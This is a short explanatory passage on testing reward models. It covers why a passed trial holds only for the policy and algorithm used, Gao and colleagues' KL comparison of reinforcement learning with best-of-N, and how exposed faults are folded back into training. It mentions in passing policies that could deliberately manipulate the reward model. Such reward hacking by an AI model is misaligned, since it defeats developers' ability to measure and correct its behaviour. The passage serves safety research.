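When a reward model passes a trial, the result applies only to the policy and algorithm used. Another policy writes different answers, which may expose faults that the first policy's answers did not. The algorithm matters because it determines how far and in what direction the policy moves. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one can't simply be applied to the other. They also warn that their curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate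 the reward model, which theirs could not.

A failure is more widely informative because it proves that the reward model has a fault. Developers can take the answers that exposed the fault and add them to the reward model's training data or to a fixed test. They then need to run a new trial, since optimising the policy may expose a different fault once the first is removed.
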